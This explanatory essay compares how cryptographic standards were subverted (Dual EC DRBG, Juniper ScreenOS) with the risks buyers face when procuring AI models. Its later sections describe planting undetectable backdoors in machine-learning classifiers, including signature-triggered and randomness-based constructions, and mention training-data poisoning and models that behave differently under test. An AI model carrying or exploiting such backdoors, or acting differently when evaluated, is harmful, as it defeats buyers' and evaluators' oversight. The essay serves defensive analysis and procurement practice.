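# What Cryptographic Standards Bodies Learned About Trusting Submitted Designs, and What AI Buyers Can Use

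## How cryptographic standards are chosen and how AI models are bought

Cryptographic standards are published specifications of the methods that computers use to keep data secret and to prove where a message came from. Banks, browsers, phones and government networks depend on them. The organisations that issue these standards often adopt designs from university researchers, companies or other government agencies, any of which could have hidden a weakness in the design. Many cryptographers believe this happened with Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that became a US standard in 2006. Standards bodies have developed practices that help keep such designs out. Governments and firms that buy artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar problem, since they also rely on something complicated that another party made, but it is less clear how much of the cryptographers' experience they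 can use.

### Algorithms, standards and the bodies that issue them

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *cryptographic algorithm* as a well-defined computation that takes inputs, including a key, and produces an output. It defines a *cryptographic key* as the parameter that determines how the algorithm operates. Two people who use the same algorithm with different keys cannot read each other's encrypted messages. The algorithm itself can be public, but a weakness in it can affect everyone who uses it, however carefully they guard their keys.

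A standard fixes an algorithm in enough detail that products from different makers can work together. NIST publishes its most basic algorithms as Federal Information Processing Standards, which US law makes mandatory for federal computer systems outside national security. Many other organisations follow them voluntarily. *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST, 2016) gives the example of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became a federal standard in 1977 and, in 1981, the American national standard that the financial industry needed. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), protects wireless networks, and every full implementation of version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, must include it.

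Governments take ciphers from outsiders partly because much of the skill is outside government. The community of cryptographers in universities and industry has grown dramatically since the 1970s, and NIST considers that it must have access to expertise "wherever this expertise resides". Federal policy also tells agencies to prefer standards that voluntary bodies have already agreed on over standards written only for government. American firms also sell products built on these algorithms abroad, where customers have little reason to trust a cipher that a US agency designed in secret. So NIST may adopt another body's standard, draft its own with outside help, or hold a competition in which researchers anywhere submit designs and try to break one another's, which is called cryptanalysis. NIST makes the final decision about its own standards in all three cases.

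The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, including the American National Standards Institute for the United States. Designs move between the two systems. For example, a 2010 ISO standard includes AES. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a more awkward role because it both intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's classified ones. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, technical staff from the two agencies meet every month, and the NSA may submit its own algorithms. NIST acknowledges a "possibility for tension" between its mission of spreading strong cryptography and the missions of law enforcement and national security agencies, but maintains that it decides independently.

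A submitter is the person, company or agency that offers a design for adoption. The selection body is the organisation that decides, such as NIST choosing a cipher or a state agency choosing a chatbot. An evaluator tests the design and reports to the selection body, the buyer or the public. One organisation can hold more than one role. For example, NIST analyses the candidates it chooses among, and the NSA can be submitter, adviser and user of the same standard.

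### How an AI model is made and how it reaches a buyer

Developers train an AI model rather than writing it line by line. They set up a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and run large amounts of text, images or other data through it. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths to make the next output a little better. These strengths are called the model's parameters, or weights. Developers often train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. That cost is enough reason for most governments to buy a model instead. The report also describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. A buyer who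 has the parameters has a very long list of numbers, and can't tell what the model will do by reading them.

Many buyers never hold even that, because they only have remote access. The developer or a hosting company keeps the parameters on its own machines, and the buyer sends requests and gets answers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) classes a release as proprietary when the parameters are not public and the provider mainly controls access. The buyer can test how such a model behaves, but has to take the provider's word that it is the same model an evaluator tested last month.

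An open-weight model has public trained parameters, but its training data and code are not public. Anyone can download it, keep an exact copy and run it without the developer's help. A fully open model also has public architecture, code and training data. A current example is the Swiss model family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Its developers released the parameters and the training and evaluation code, and every dataset they used is public, although some of the data has to come from its original providers. Fully open releases are probably in the minority. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about the first and largest stage of training, covered 41 selected releases and classed 27 as open weights only. The other 14 offered either substantial access to code and data or enough information to support outside reproduction, which is a looser test than full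 openness.

Buying a model is separate from certifying one. In procurement, a buyer chooses a product for its own use and signs a contract for it. In certification, an outside body checks a product against a stated requirement and issues a finding that any number of buyers can rely on. The certifier need not want the product, and the certificate covers only what the requirement covers. Cryptography has a similar split. NIST chooses the algorithms, and accredited laboratories then check that products implement them, which is called validation.

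A large purchase can resemble a standard, though. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari describe cooperative purchasing, in which one US state runs the bidding and negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can join without repeating the process. This saves money but locks many jurisdictions into one choice, which may have received little scrutiny. Kim and Kesari write that ordinary procurement weighs cost, vendor qualifications and legal compliance but typically lacks the capacity to assess algorithmic risk. Only 3.0% of the provisions in the state AI contracts they analysed dealt with cybersecurity.

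### Who could subvert a choice

A subverted submission is a design offered for adoption in which someone, not necessarily the submitter, has deliberately hidden a weakness they can exploit. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the saboteur, who puts a weakness in, from the attacker, who later uses it, and sorts past cases by where the weakness entered.

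A submitter acting as an organisation can attempt the most ambitious plan, which is to get a design with a deliberate weakness adopted as a public standard. The weakness would then reach everyone who follows the standard and would be hard to remove. However, the plan may need many people in several organisations to cooperate or be persuaded.

A single employee of an honest submitter could plant a flaw without any such conspiracy. A duplicated line of code, "goto fail", made some versions of Apple's operating systems skip the check of a server's signature, so an impostor could pass as any website. Schneier and colleagues saw no reason to think anyone had put it there on purpose, but they point out that one engineer with access could have. At an AI company, someone who prepares training data or runs the fine-tuning is in a comparable position. Outsiders can tamper with the data too, because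 developers collect much of it from elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists adversarial content in training or fine-tuning data among the things that can compromise a model's safety training. Adding chosen examples to the data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants is called poisoning.

The selection body, or an agency with influence over it, can also weaken a sound proposal. IBM first designed DES with 64-bit keys. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56, which made the cipher 256 times easier to break by trying every key than the 64-bit design. Everyone could see the shorter key, so it was not a backdoor, but a change to a less conspicuous part of the design might have gone unnoticed.

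The last party is whoever implements or delivers the product. The export version of Lotus Notes 4.0, a 1990s office program, encrypted messages with 64-bit keys but attached 24 of those bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read, so the NSA had to guess only 40 bits while everyone else had to guess 64. Lotus documented this openly, though many customers may not have known. A company that hosts an AI model, or a reseller that fine-tunes an open-weight model before delivery, has comparable power over what the buyer gets, and an evaluation of the original model would not reveal any changes the company or reseller had made.

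### Backdoors, mistakes and behaviour nobody intended

A backdoor is a weakness or behaviour that its maker intends to keep hidden and that people who know its secret can use. In an AI model, the secret is usually a trigger, an input that activates the hidden behaviour.

Honest mistakes can do as much damage as sabotage. In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a free operating system, disabled two lines of code because a debugging tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the fresh randomness for making keys. For almost two years, affected systems generated keys from a pool of only 32,767 possibilities, few enough for an attacker to compute them all in advance. Nobody noticed during that time, even though the source code was public. Schneier and colleagues treat this as an accident but include it in their survey of sabotage because a deliberate version would have looked the same.

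Who can exploit a weakness helps show whether it was deliberate or accidental. Anyone who learned of the Debian flaw could exploit it, whereas only someone who holds a particular secret number can exploit Dual EC. A weakness restricted in this way is hard to explain as a mistake. A weakness that anyone can exploit may still be deliberate, because a saboteur who does not mind other people using it can plant one that looks exactly like carelessness.

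AI models can fail in a way that has no close counterpart in cipher design. A model may invent facts, write flawed code or give misleading advice as a result of its training, even though no one planted the behaviour or made an identifiable error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes such failures as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. It also notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk afterwards. So a model that behaves well under evaluation and badly in service may or may not have a backdoor. Buyers who treat every bad surprise as sabotage will accuse honest suppliers, but if they always blame training, saboteurs can pass off a backdoor as a training fault.

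### What an attacker gains from repeated attempts

Reviewers miss honest mistakes too, but only an attacker would deliberately produce many weak designs to see which one gets through. Suppose an attacker submits *n* weak designs, perhaps under different names, and each independently has the same probability *p* of surviving review, so catching one doesn't change the chance of catching another. The reviewers catch all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

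| Chance that one weak design survives | 1 offered | 5 offered | 10 offered | 20 offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

If an attacker submits ten weak designs, a review that catches nine in ten will miss at least one about two times in three. A design that survives review must still be selected. If nine sound designs also survive and the selection body picks one survivor at random, a single weak design with a 10% chance of survival wins 1% of the time, and ten such designs together win about 9% of the time. The attacker's chance of winning grows almost in proportion to the number of weak designs submitted.

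Independence is the weakest assumption here, and dropping it could lower or raise the estimate. All ten designs might use the same trick. If there is an even chance that the reviewers know the trick and catch every design, and otherwise each design has a 20% chance of surviving, a single design still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of the ten survives drops from 65% to about 45%. More submissions also leave reviewers less time for each. If that raises every weak design's chance of surviving to 20%, at least one of the ten survives 89% of the time.

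Cryptographers have worried about this second effect. In his satirical talk *Standardization for the black hat*, Daniel J. Bernstein plays a would-be saboteur who recommends flooding reviewers with work. NIST's competition for SHA-3, a standard for computing short fingerprints of data, occupied about 200 cryptographers for years, and Bernstein lists eleven other cryptographic documents that NIST issued over the same period. Reviewers caught a severe flaw in one encryption scheme, EAX Prime, just before NIST would have standardised it, but they found an error in the security proofs of another, GCM, only years after NIST had adopted it. Bernstein's saboteur takes credit for that delay. None of this is evidence that anyone flooded the reviewers on purpose, but an attacker would have benefited anyway.

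An AI supplier can also repeat the attempt by offering one subverted model to many buyers. If ten agencies review the model separately and don't share their findings, the table applies with agencies in place of designs. If the first agency to find the backdoor publishes its findings, the other nine can refuse the model, and the attacker gets close to a single try against the combined skill of all ten.

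The important questions are therefore which practices lower an attacker's chance of getting a weak design adopted, and why they work. Most of these practices were developed for algorithms that a specialist can read in full and that have a specification fixing the correct output for every input. AI models have neither property. Which of the practices depend on these properties, and which would work without them?

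## Dual EC DRBG: how a suspected backdoor became a standard

From December 2005 anyone could download a draft specification of Dual EC DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator). Cryptographers had already found serious faults in the design when NIST made it a standard in June 2006. By August 2007 four separate groups had done so, but NIST did not move to drop it until 2014.

### What a random-number generator does

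Encryption depends on secret numbers that outsiders cannot guess. A computer can collect only a little true randomness from its hardware, so it uses a pseudorandom number generator to turn that randomness, called the seed, into as many numbers as its programs need. The generator keeps an internal number called the state. At each step, one fixed calculation updates the state and another produces an output from it. Both calculations are public, so anyone who learns the state can reproduce every later output.

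Programs send some of these outputs over the network unencrypted. When a browser connects to a website through TLS, for example, the two sides first exchange random values that any eavesdropper can read. The server may then use the same generator to make the secret keys for that connection. A safe generator must therefore make it impossible to work back from an output to the state, but a person who holds one particular secret number can do this with Dual EC.

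### The algorithm and its trapdoor

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. A fixed rule, called addition, combines any two points to give another point on the curve. Adding together s copies of a point P gives the point sP. Computers can calculate sP quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP. Much of modern cryptography relies on that difficulty.

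Dual EC has two fixed public points, P and Q. In the smallest of its three versions the state s is a 256-bit number, and each step works as follows:

1. The generator replaces s with x(sP), the x-coordinate of the point sP.
2. Using the new s, it calculates x(sQ), removes the top 16 bits and releases the other 240 bits, which make 30 bytes.

The points on this curve form a group of prime size, so for any P and Q some number d satisfies P = dQ. Finding d from the two points is the infeasible backwards problem. But a designer who picks d first and then calculates one point from the other knows it from the start. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, a set of slides from 2007, set out what such a person could do after seeing one block of output:

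1. Try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the true x(sQ).
2. Solve the curve equation for y in each case. About half the candidates have no solution. The rest have two, y and −y, which lead to the same answer, so the attacker keeps one of them and has about 2¹⁵ possible values for sQ.
3. Multiply each by d. For the correct candidate, d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and x(sP) is the generator's next state.
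4. Run the generator forward from each candidate state and keep the one that matches the next bytes of real output.

Shumow and Ferguson, both of Microsoft, tried this with a Q they had made themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output (one full block and two bytes of the next) were enough to identify the state.

The numbers in this toy example are far too small for real use. The curve is y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1) and the secret d = 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6). The generator releases only the last decimal digit of x(sQ), to imitate the missing bits.

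| Step | Hidden state s | x(sQ) | Digit released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

An attacker who sees the first digit, 6, knows that the full coordinate was 6 or 16. If it was 6, the point was (6, 3) or its mirror image. Multiplying by 3 gives a point with x-coordinate 16, so the next state would be 16 and the next digit 0. If it was 16, multiplying the point (16, 13) by 3 gives (5, 16), so the next state would be 5 and the next digit 9. The generator releases a 9, so the attacker now knows that the state is 5 and can calculate every later digit, starting with 0. Anyone could find d by trial on a curve this small, but on the real one only the person who made the points could be expected to know it.

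The designers could have closed the trapdoor in either of two simple ways. They could have derived Q from the output of a public scrambling function, so that nobody, including them, would know d. Or they could have made the generator discard about half of each output instead of 16 bits, which would have left an attacker far too many possibilities to try.

### How Dual EC got into the standards

The NSA contributed Dual EC to an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee that was writing a random-number standard for banks. NIST staff also worked on the committee. When John Kelsey of NIST joined the project in 2003, Dual EC was already in the draft.

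ISO had almost finished its own standard that year without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved the draft. The United States then objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft, according to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). The replacement included Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. ISO published its standard in 2005 with Dual EC included.

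In October 2004, Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, to ask where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key would be the secret behind the trapdoor. Johnson added that Q could have come from an open procedure, "but NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not seen at the time why this mattered. Elliptic curves were outside his field, and in an internal draft on the security of Dual EC he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks.

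Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, who also took part in the ANSI discussions, did understand the trapdoor. They were at Certicom, a Canadian company that held patents on elliptic-curve methods, and in January 2005 they filed a provisional patent application. It described the trapdoor, how it might be used to give law enforcement access to keys, and how to choose P and Q so that no trapdoor could exist. Certicom apparently did not report the problem to the committee. But the US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, to check whether it should be secret. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the trapdoor by April 2005.

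The committee heard of the concern from Niels Ferguson, apparently also in 2005. In the mailing-list message *how could ECC params be subverted & other*, Kelsey (2013) recalled the discussion taking place in 2006 or early 2007, but he dated it to 2005 in later slides. The earlier date fits better because NIST had already responded to the concern in the text it adopted in June 2006. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to pass certification, and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

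NIST added instructions for making new points but advised against using them and refused to certify products that did. Kelsey wrote in the December 2013 slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that, as far as NIST knew, nobody ever used the option. According to minutes of a 2014 meeting at NIST, the agency left the algorithm otherwise unchanged because the Defense Department was already using it and NIST thought a backdoor unlikely. NIST staff said at the meeting that they had asked whether they believed a trapdoor existed, when they should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have one. They could have answered the second question without judging the NSA's honesty.

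All of this happened out of public view. The first public warnings were about a different fault, a slight bias in the output. About half of all numbers are x-coordinates of points on the curve, and the generator drops only 16 bits from each x-coordinate, which leaves traces of that pattern. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed this in a paper he sent to NIST in March 2006. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack and called the generator insecure. NIST's comment deadline had passed on 1 February, but NIST had acted on a comment that arrived on 31 March and was still editing the text in May. In June it published the standard, Special Publication 800-90, without fixing the bias.

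Gjøsteen considered the practical effect of the bias modest, which may help explain why NIST accepted it. The obvious fix, releasing far fewer bits at each step, would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. NIST could have blocked a possible act of sabotage in 2006 by fixing an ordinary quality fault, without suspecting anyone.

### The warnings that came after adoption

The World Intellectual Property Organization published Certicom's patent application on 27 July 2006, a month after the standard came out. Anyone could then read a full explanation of the trapdoor, but hardly anyone did. Brown later wrote that he had tried to publicize the possibility "at first quietly".

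In March 2007 NIST changed the algorithm in a way that helped a holder of d. Programs can mix extra input, such as the time of day, into the state before each request. The 2006 version mixed this input into the old state s before multiplying by P. An attacker who had recovered sP but not s could not compute the next state, even after guessing the input. The 2007 version updates the state once more at the end of each request. The next extra input is therefore mixed into x(sP), which the attacker knows, so guessing the input is enough to compute the next state. NIST's stated purpose was to protect earlier outputs from someone who steals the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that mixing in fresh input before the final update would have given the same protection more simply, without restoring the attack.

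Shumow and Ferguson gave their talk that August at the main annual conference on cryptography. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer knew d. In November Schneier, in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised readers of *Wired* not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST replied to him by letter that it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers, so it was keeping the algorithm. But such evidence was never likely to turn up, because nothing about the numbers shows whether anyone has them.

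Cryptographers considered the matter settled and assumed that no one would use Dual EC, which was hundreds to thousands of times slower than the alternatives, depending on who measured it and how. But software developers tend to rely on standards rather than read the research literature, and NIST kept certifying products that contained Dual EC. The cr.yp.to blog post *NIST's cryptographic standardization process* (2014) counts 73 such certifications between July 2008 and March 2014. RSA Security even made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a library that other firms built into their own products.

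On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *ProPublica* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA programme, with a budget of about $250 million a year, that worked in part by influencing standards. Within days, NIST told users to stop using Dual EC. On 21 April 2014 NIST removed it from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It published the final revision in June 2015.

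### What the evidence shows about intent

The documents establish that the NSA supplied the algorithm and generated its constants by a method it kept secret. Johnson's email is contemporary evidence that the NSA also stopped him from proposing a safe way to choose Q. The Snowden reports suggest that the NSA deliberately weakened a standard, but the evidence that it was Dual EC is less direct. Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes that the leaked material referred to an unnamed 2006 NIST standard. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a fatal weakness in the standard, which two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007. This description fits Dual EC and no other known standard. The *Times* later named Dual EC, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013).

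The claim that the NSA kept d and used it remains an inference. Nobody has published d, and nobody can derive it from P and Q. An honest designer could have generated Q from a random d and then destroyed d, which is roughly what Kelsey assumed had happened. He hadn't expected deliberate bad advice from another part of the government, and he thought such a slow algorithm was a strange place for a backdoor. After the leaks, he wrote that he knew of no hard proof, but that a backdoor was "the way to bet". *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* quotes Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, who thought the evidence supported the hypothesis that the NSA had been caught with "its hands in the cookie jar".

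Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent account in May 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC in the standard so that it could use the algorithm itself, and expected nobody else to use something so ugly and slow. This would explain why the NSA cared about certifying existing devices, but not why Johnson could not discuss a safer Q. It is also hard to reconcile with a Reuters report of December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred generator in BSAFE. RSA's chairman said that the default had helped the company meet government certification requirements, although NIST had approved three faster generators in the same document. An innocent account needs a separate excuse for each piece of evidence. No single piece proves sabotage, but together they make it by far the most likely explanation.

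### How long an attack takes

George also said he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and recover the state in practice, and that no one had done it. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues had posted such an experiment the month before, in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They replaced the standard constants in each of four widely used TLS libraries with a pair for which they knew d. For three of the libraries, this meant reverse-engineering the compiled programs to find every number that depended on P and Q. They then ran the libraries as servers, recorded the opening messages of connections, and measured the worst-case time a cluster of 16 processors needed to recover the state.

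| Library and situation | What the attacker has or must guess | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | More than 30 consecutive output bytes | 0.04 minutes |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 bytes of a block, so 32 bits missing | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections seen | 28 bytes of a block | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection seen | A partly altered session number | 183 minutes |
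| OpenSSL, repaired, most extra input known | The clock time in microseconds | 0.02 minutes |
| OpenSSL, repaired, less extra input known | The clock time and a process number | 83 minutes |

Attack times vary because of details that have nothing to do with the standard. TLS reveals 28 random bytes in each greeting, two fewer than a full block, and each missing byte multiplies the work by 256. The C version of BSAFE saves leftover bytes for the next request, which happens to expose a longer unbroken run. OpenSSL mixes in extra input, and in its last case each unknown bit of an internal counter would double the time. OpenSSL also had a bug that stopped it from running with Dual EC at all, despite its certificate, so the team had to fix it before attacking it. None of the attacks they carried out depended on NIST's 2007 change.

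The study showed that anyone who knew d could have read real traffic with modest computing power. It assumed that the attacker knows d, so it is not evidence about whether anyone does. The attack also works on recordings of old connections. With some types of signature, it also reveals the server's long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server. About 1,000 processors would finish most of these attacks within a minute.

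A proposed TLS extension called Extended Random would have made the slower attacks faster. It lets each side send a longer public random value, which supplies the missing bytes and cuts the work from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵. The Defense Department requested and funded the proposal in 2008, and an NSA employee co-wrote it. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014), a page by researchers who studied Dual EC, identifies no security benefit and leaves open whether the NSA wrongly believed there was one or wanted to make attacks easier. The internet's standards body never adopted the extension, but BSAFE included it as an option.

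### Juniper: someone else changes the constant

Juniper Networks makes devices that create virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that organisations use to connect their offices or staff over the internet. In October 2008 it added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's. It said in 2013 that this protected its customers, and that a second generator also protected them by processing Dual EC's output before anything else could use it.

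Both protections were doubtful. Generating its own Q protected Juniper's users only if nobody knew the matching d, and Juniper has never explained how it made its Q. The second generator never ran. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed the code from the finished software in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018). They found that the generator's main loop was supposed to run until a counter reached 32, but the earlier routine that called Dual EC had already set that counter to 32. The loop therefore never started, and programs received raw Dual EC output. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in this routine read it without seeing the problem.

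The 2008 release also lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, the random values that the device sends unencrypted when it sets up a VPN. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of one block for the calculation to be feasible, so the old length would have prevented the attack. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. No one can tell from the software alone whether the combination was accidental or deliberate.

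In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The replacement required only a new x-coordinate and a new expected answer for the generator's self-test. Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q would have lost the ability to read the traffic, and whoever chose the new Q presumably gained it. Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years. The generator's output looked as random as before to anyone without the new d, so no test of the output could have found the switch. In December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code".

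To confirm what the intruder could have done, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each one using only its recorded traffic.

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for access that works only for the holder of a secret. Dual EC appears to meet that description, since outsiders can't calculate d. The 2012 intruder didn't need to calculate it, because ScreenOS already used Dual EC and the intruder only had to change Q. Adding a backdoor to a sound product usually requires large changes that a reviewer may notice. Juniper's first repair restored its old Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

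## Can an AI model hide a backdoor that its buyer cannot find?

The intruder who altered Juniper's software changed one number, and no test of the random-number generator's output could have revealed it. In 2022 four theorists proved that someone who trains an AI model can hide a backdoor equally well in at least some kinds of model. Their strongest proof does not cover the large language models behind today's chatbots. The evidence for those models comes from experiments, in which planting a backdoor has generally been easier than finding one.

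### A backdoor made from a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank can measure its accuracy on past customers. But the company wants to sell a way to get any loan approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount.

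It can do so with a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme gives its user a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. The company proceeds as follows:

1. It generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one.
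2. It treats every input as a message (the details that matter) followed by a slot (the digits that don't).
3. It adds a second network beside the classifier, which uses the public key to check whether the slot holds a valid signature of the message. If it doesn't, the classifier's own answer goes through. If it does, the second network overrides that answer.
4. To get a loan approved, the company signs the customer's details and writes the signature into the slot.

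An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs has *black-box* access. This evaluator would have to forge a signature to notice the backdoor. If each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a common design target in cryptography, a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success.

An evaluator with *white-box* access also has the model's parameters and can easily find the signature check by inspecting them, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). But even this evaluator cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. Watching the company use the backdoor doesn't help either, because each signature works for only one message.

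Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. A bank that fine-tuned the classifier on its own data as a precaution could end up with the same classifier.

### A backdoor planted through randomness alone

The second construction withstands white-box inspection, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model. A random-feature model has one hidden layer of units. Each unit multiplies the input numbers by its own list of random weights, adds up the results and a random offset, and takes a cosine. Training never changes these random weights. It only decides how much each unit counts towards the total, and the sign of the total is the answer:

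h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here gᵢ is the list of random weights for unit i, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of each weight times the matching entry of the input x, bᵢ is the offset, and wᵢ is the trained part.

A cosine repeats after a full turn and changes sign after half a turn. Suppose that adding some fixed list of numbers k to the input moves every unit by half a turn, give or take whole turns. Every cosine then changes sign, and so does the answer. In an honest model a given k would move each unit by a different fraction of a turn. The dishonest trainer picks k first and then draws weights that look random but make ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ very close to a whole number plus one half for every unit. A toy model with three units, whose trained weights are 1, 2 and 1, behaves like this:

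| Unit | Turns before | Cosine | Turns that k adds | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.5 | −0.59 |

The total is 0.81 − 0.62 + 0.59 = 0.78 before and −0.78 after, so an approval becomes a refusal.

Telling the doctored weights from honest ones means solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Those problems also underlie much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The evaluator cannot tell the weights apart even with all of them, the training data and the random numbers the trainer says it used. This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. The same k works on every input, so anyone who obtains one original input and its altered version can subtract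 one from the other and use the backdoor too.

The supplier here runs the prescribed training algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A mathematical proof that the supplier carried out every training step correctly would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from. Dual EC had the same gap, since the algorithm was public and only the origin of its constants was secret.

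### Which models the proofs cover

The 2022 paper also gives a variant for networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The three results rest on different assumptions:

| Backdoor | Models covered | Evaluator's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) |
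| Random cosine units | One hidden layer | White-box, with training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU units | One hidden layer | White-box, with training data | Finding a faint sparse pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard |

Hardly any cryptographer doubts the first assumption, because most of modern cryptography would fail without it. The restriction to one hidden layer matters more. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why the white-box proofs do not carry over to ordinary pre-trained models. First, those models have many layers, and a planted signal must survive all of them. Second, the proofs compare doctored weights with honest weights drawn from a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a commercial model's trained weights. So nobody has proved by this route that a backdoor in such a model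 is undetectable, but the evaluator also has no description of what clean weights look like.

Researchers have tried other ways to put backdoors in language models. Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two that do the same thing are impossible to tell apart. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as far from practical. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks directly into a language model's weights. As with the signature backdoor, someone who holds the weights cannot feasibly trigger the hidden behaviour but may be able to see that something is there. A buyer with only remote access to a model could not see either backdoor.

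### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can be impossible, a buyer might try to disarm any backdoor without first checking whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

The method comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and the user needs x + y. The user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of those two answers, in which u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user repeats the process with new values of u and takes the most common result, without learning which inputs were faulty.

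For a model that predicts a number, the method assumes that the true values nearly follow a linear formula. To get a safe prediction for one input, the defender picks two random points on a line with it, queries the model at both, and extrapolates. The points are chosen so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. A backdoor that corrupts the outputs for many ordinary inputs would fail the accuracy test, so both outputs are probably uncorrupted. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of an occasional bad pair. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, although the error can. The same paper has methods for polynomial formulas, and one that builds a complete clean model when the true function resembles, for example, a shallow decision tree.

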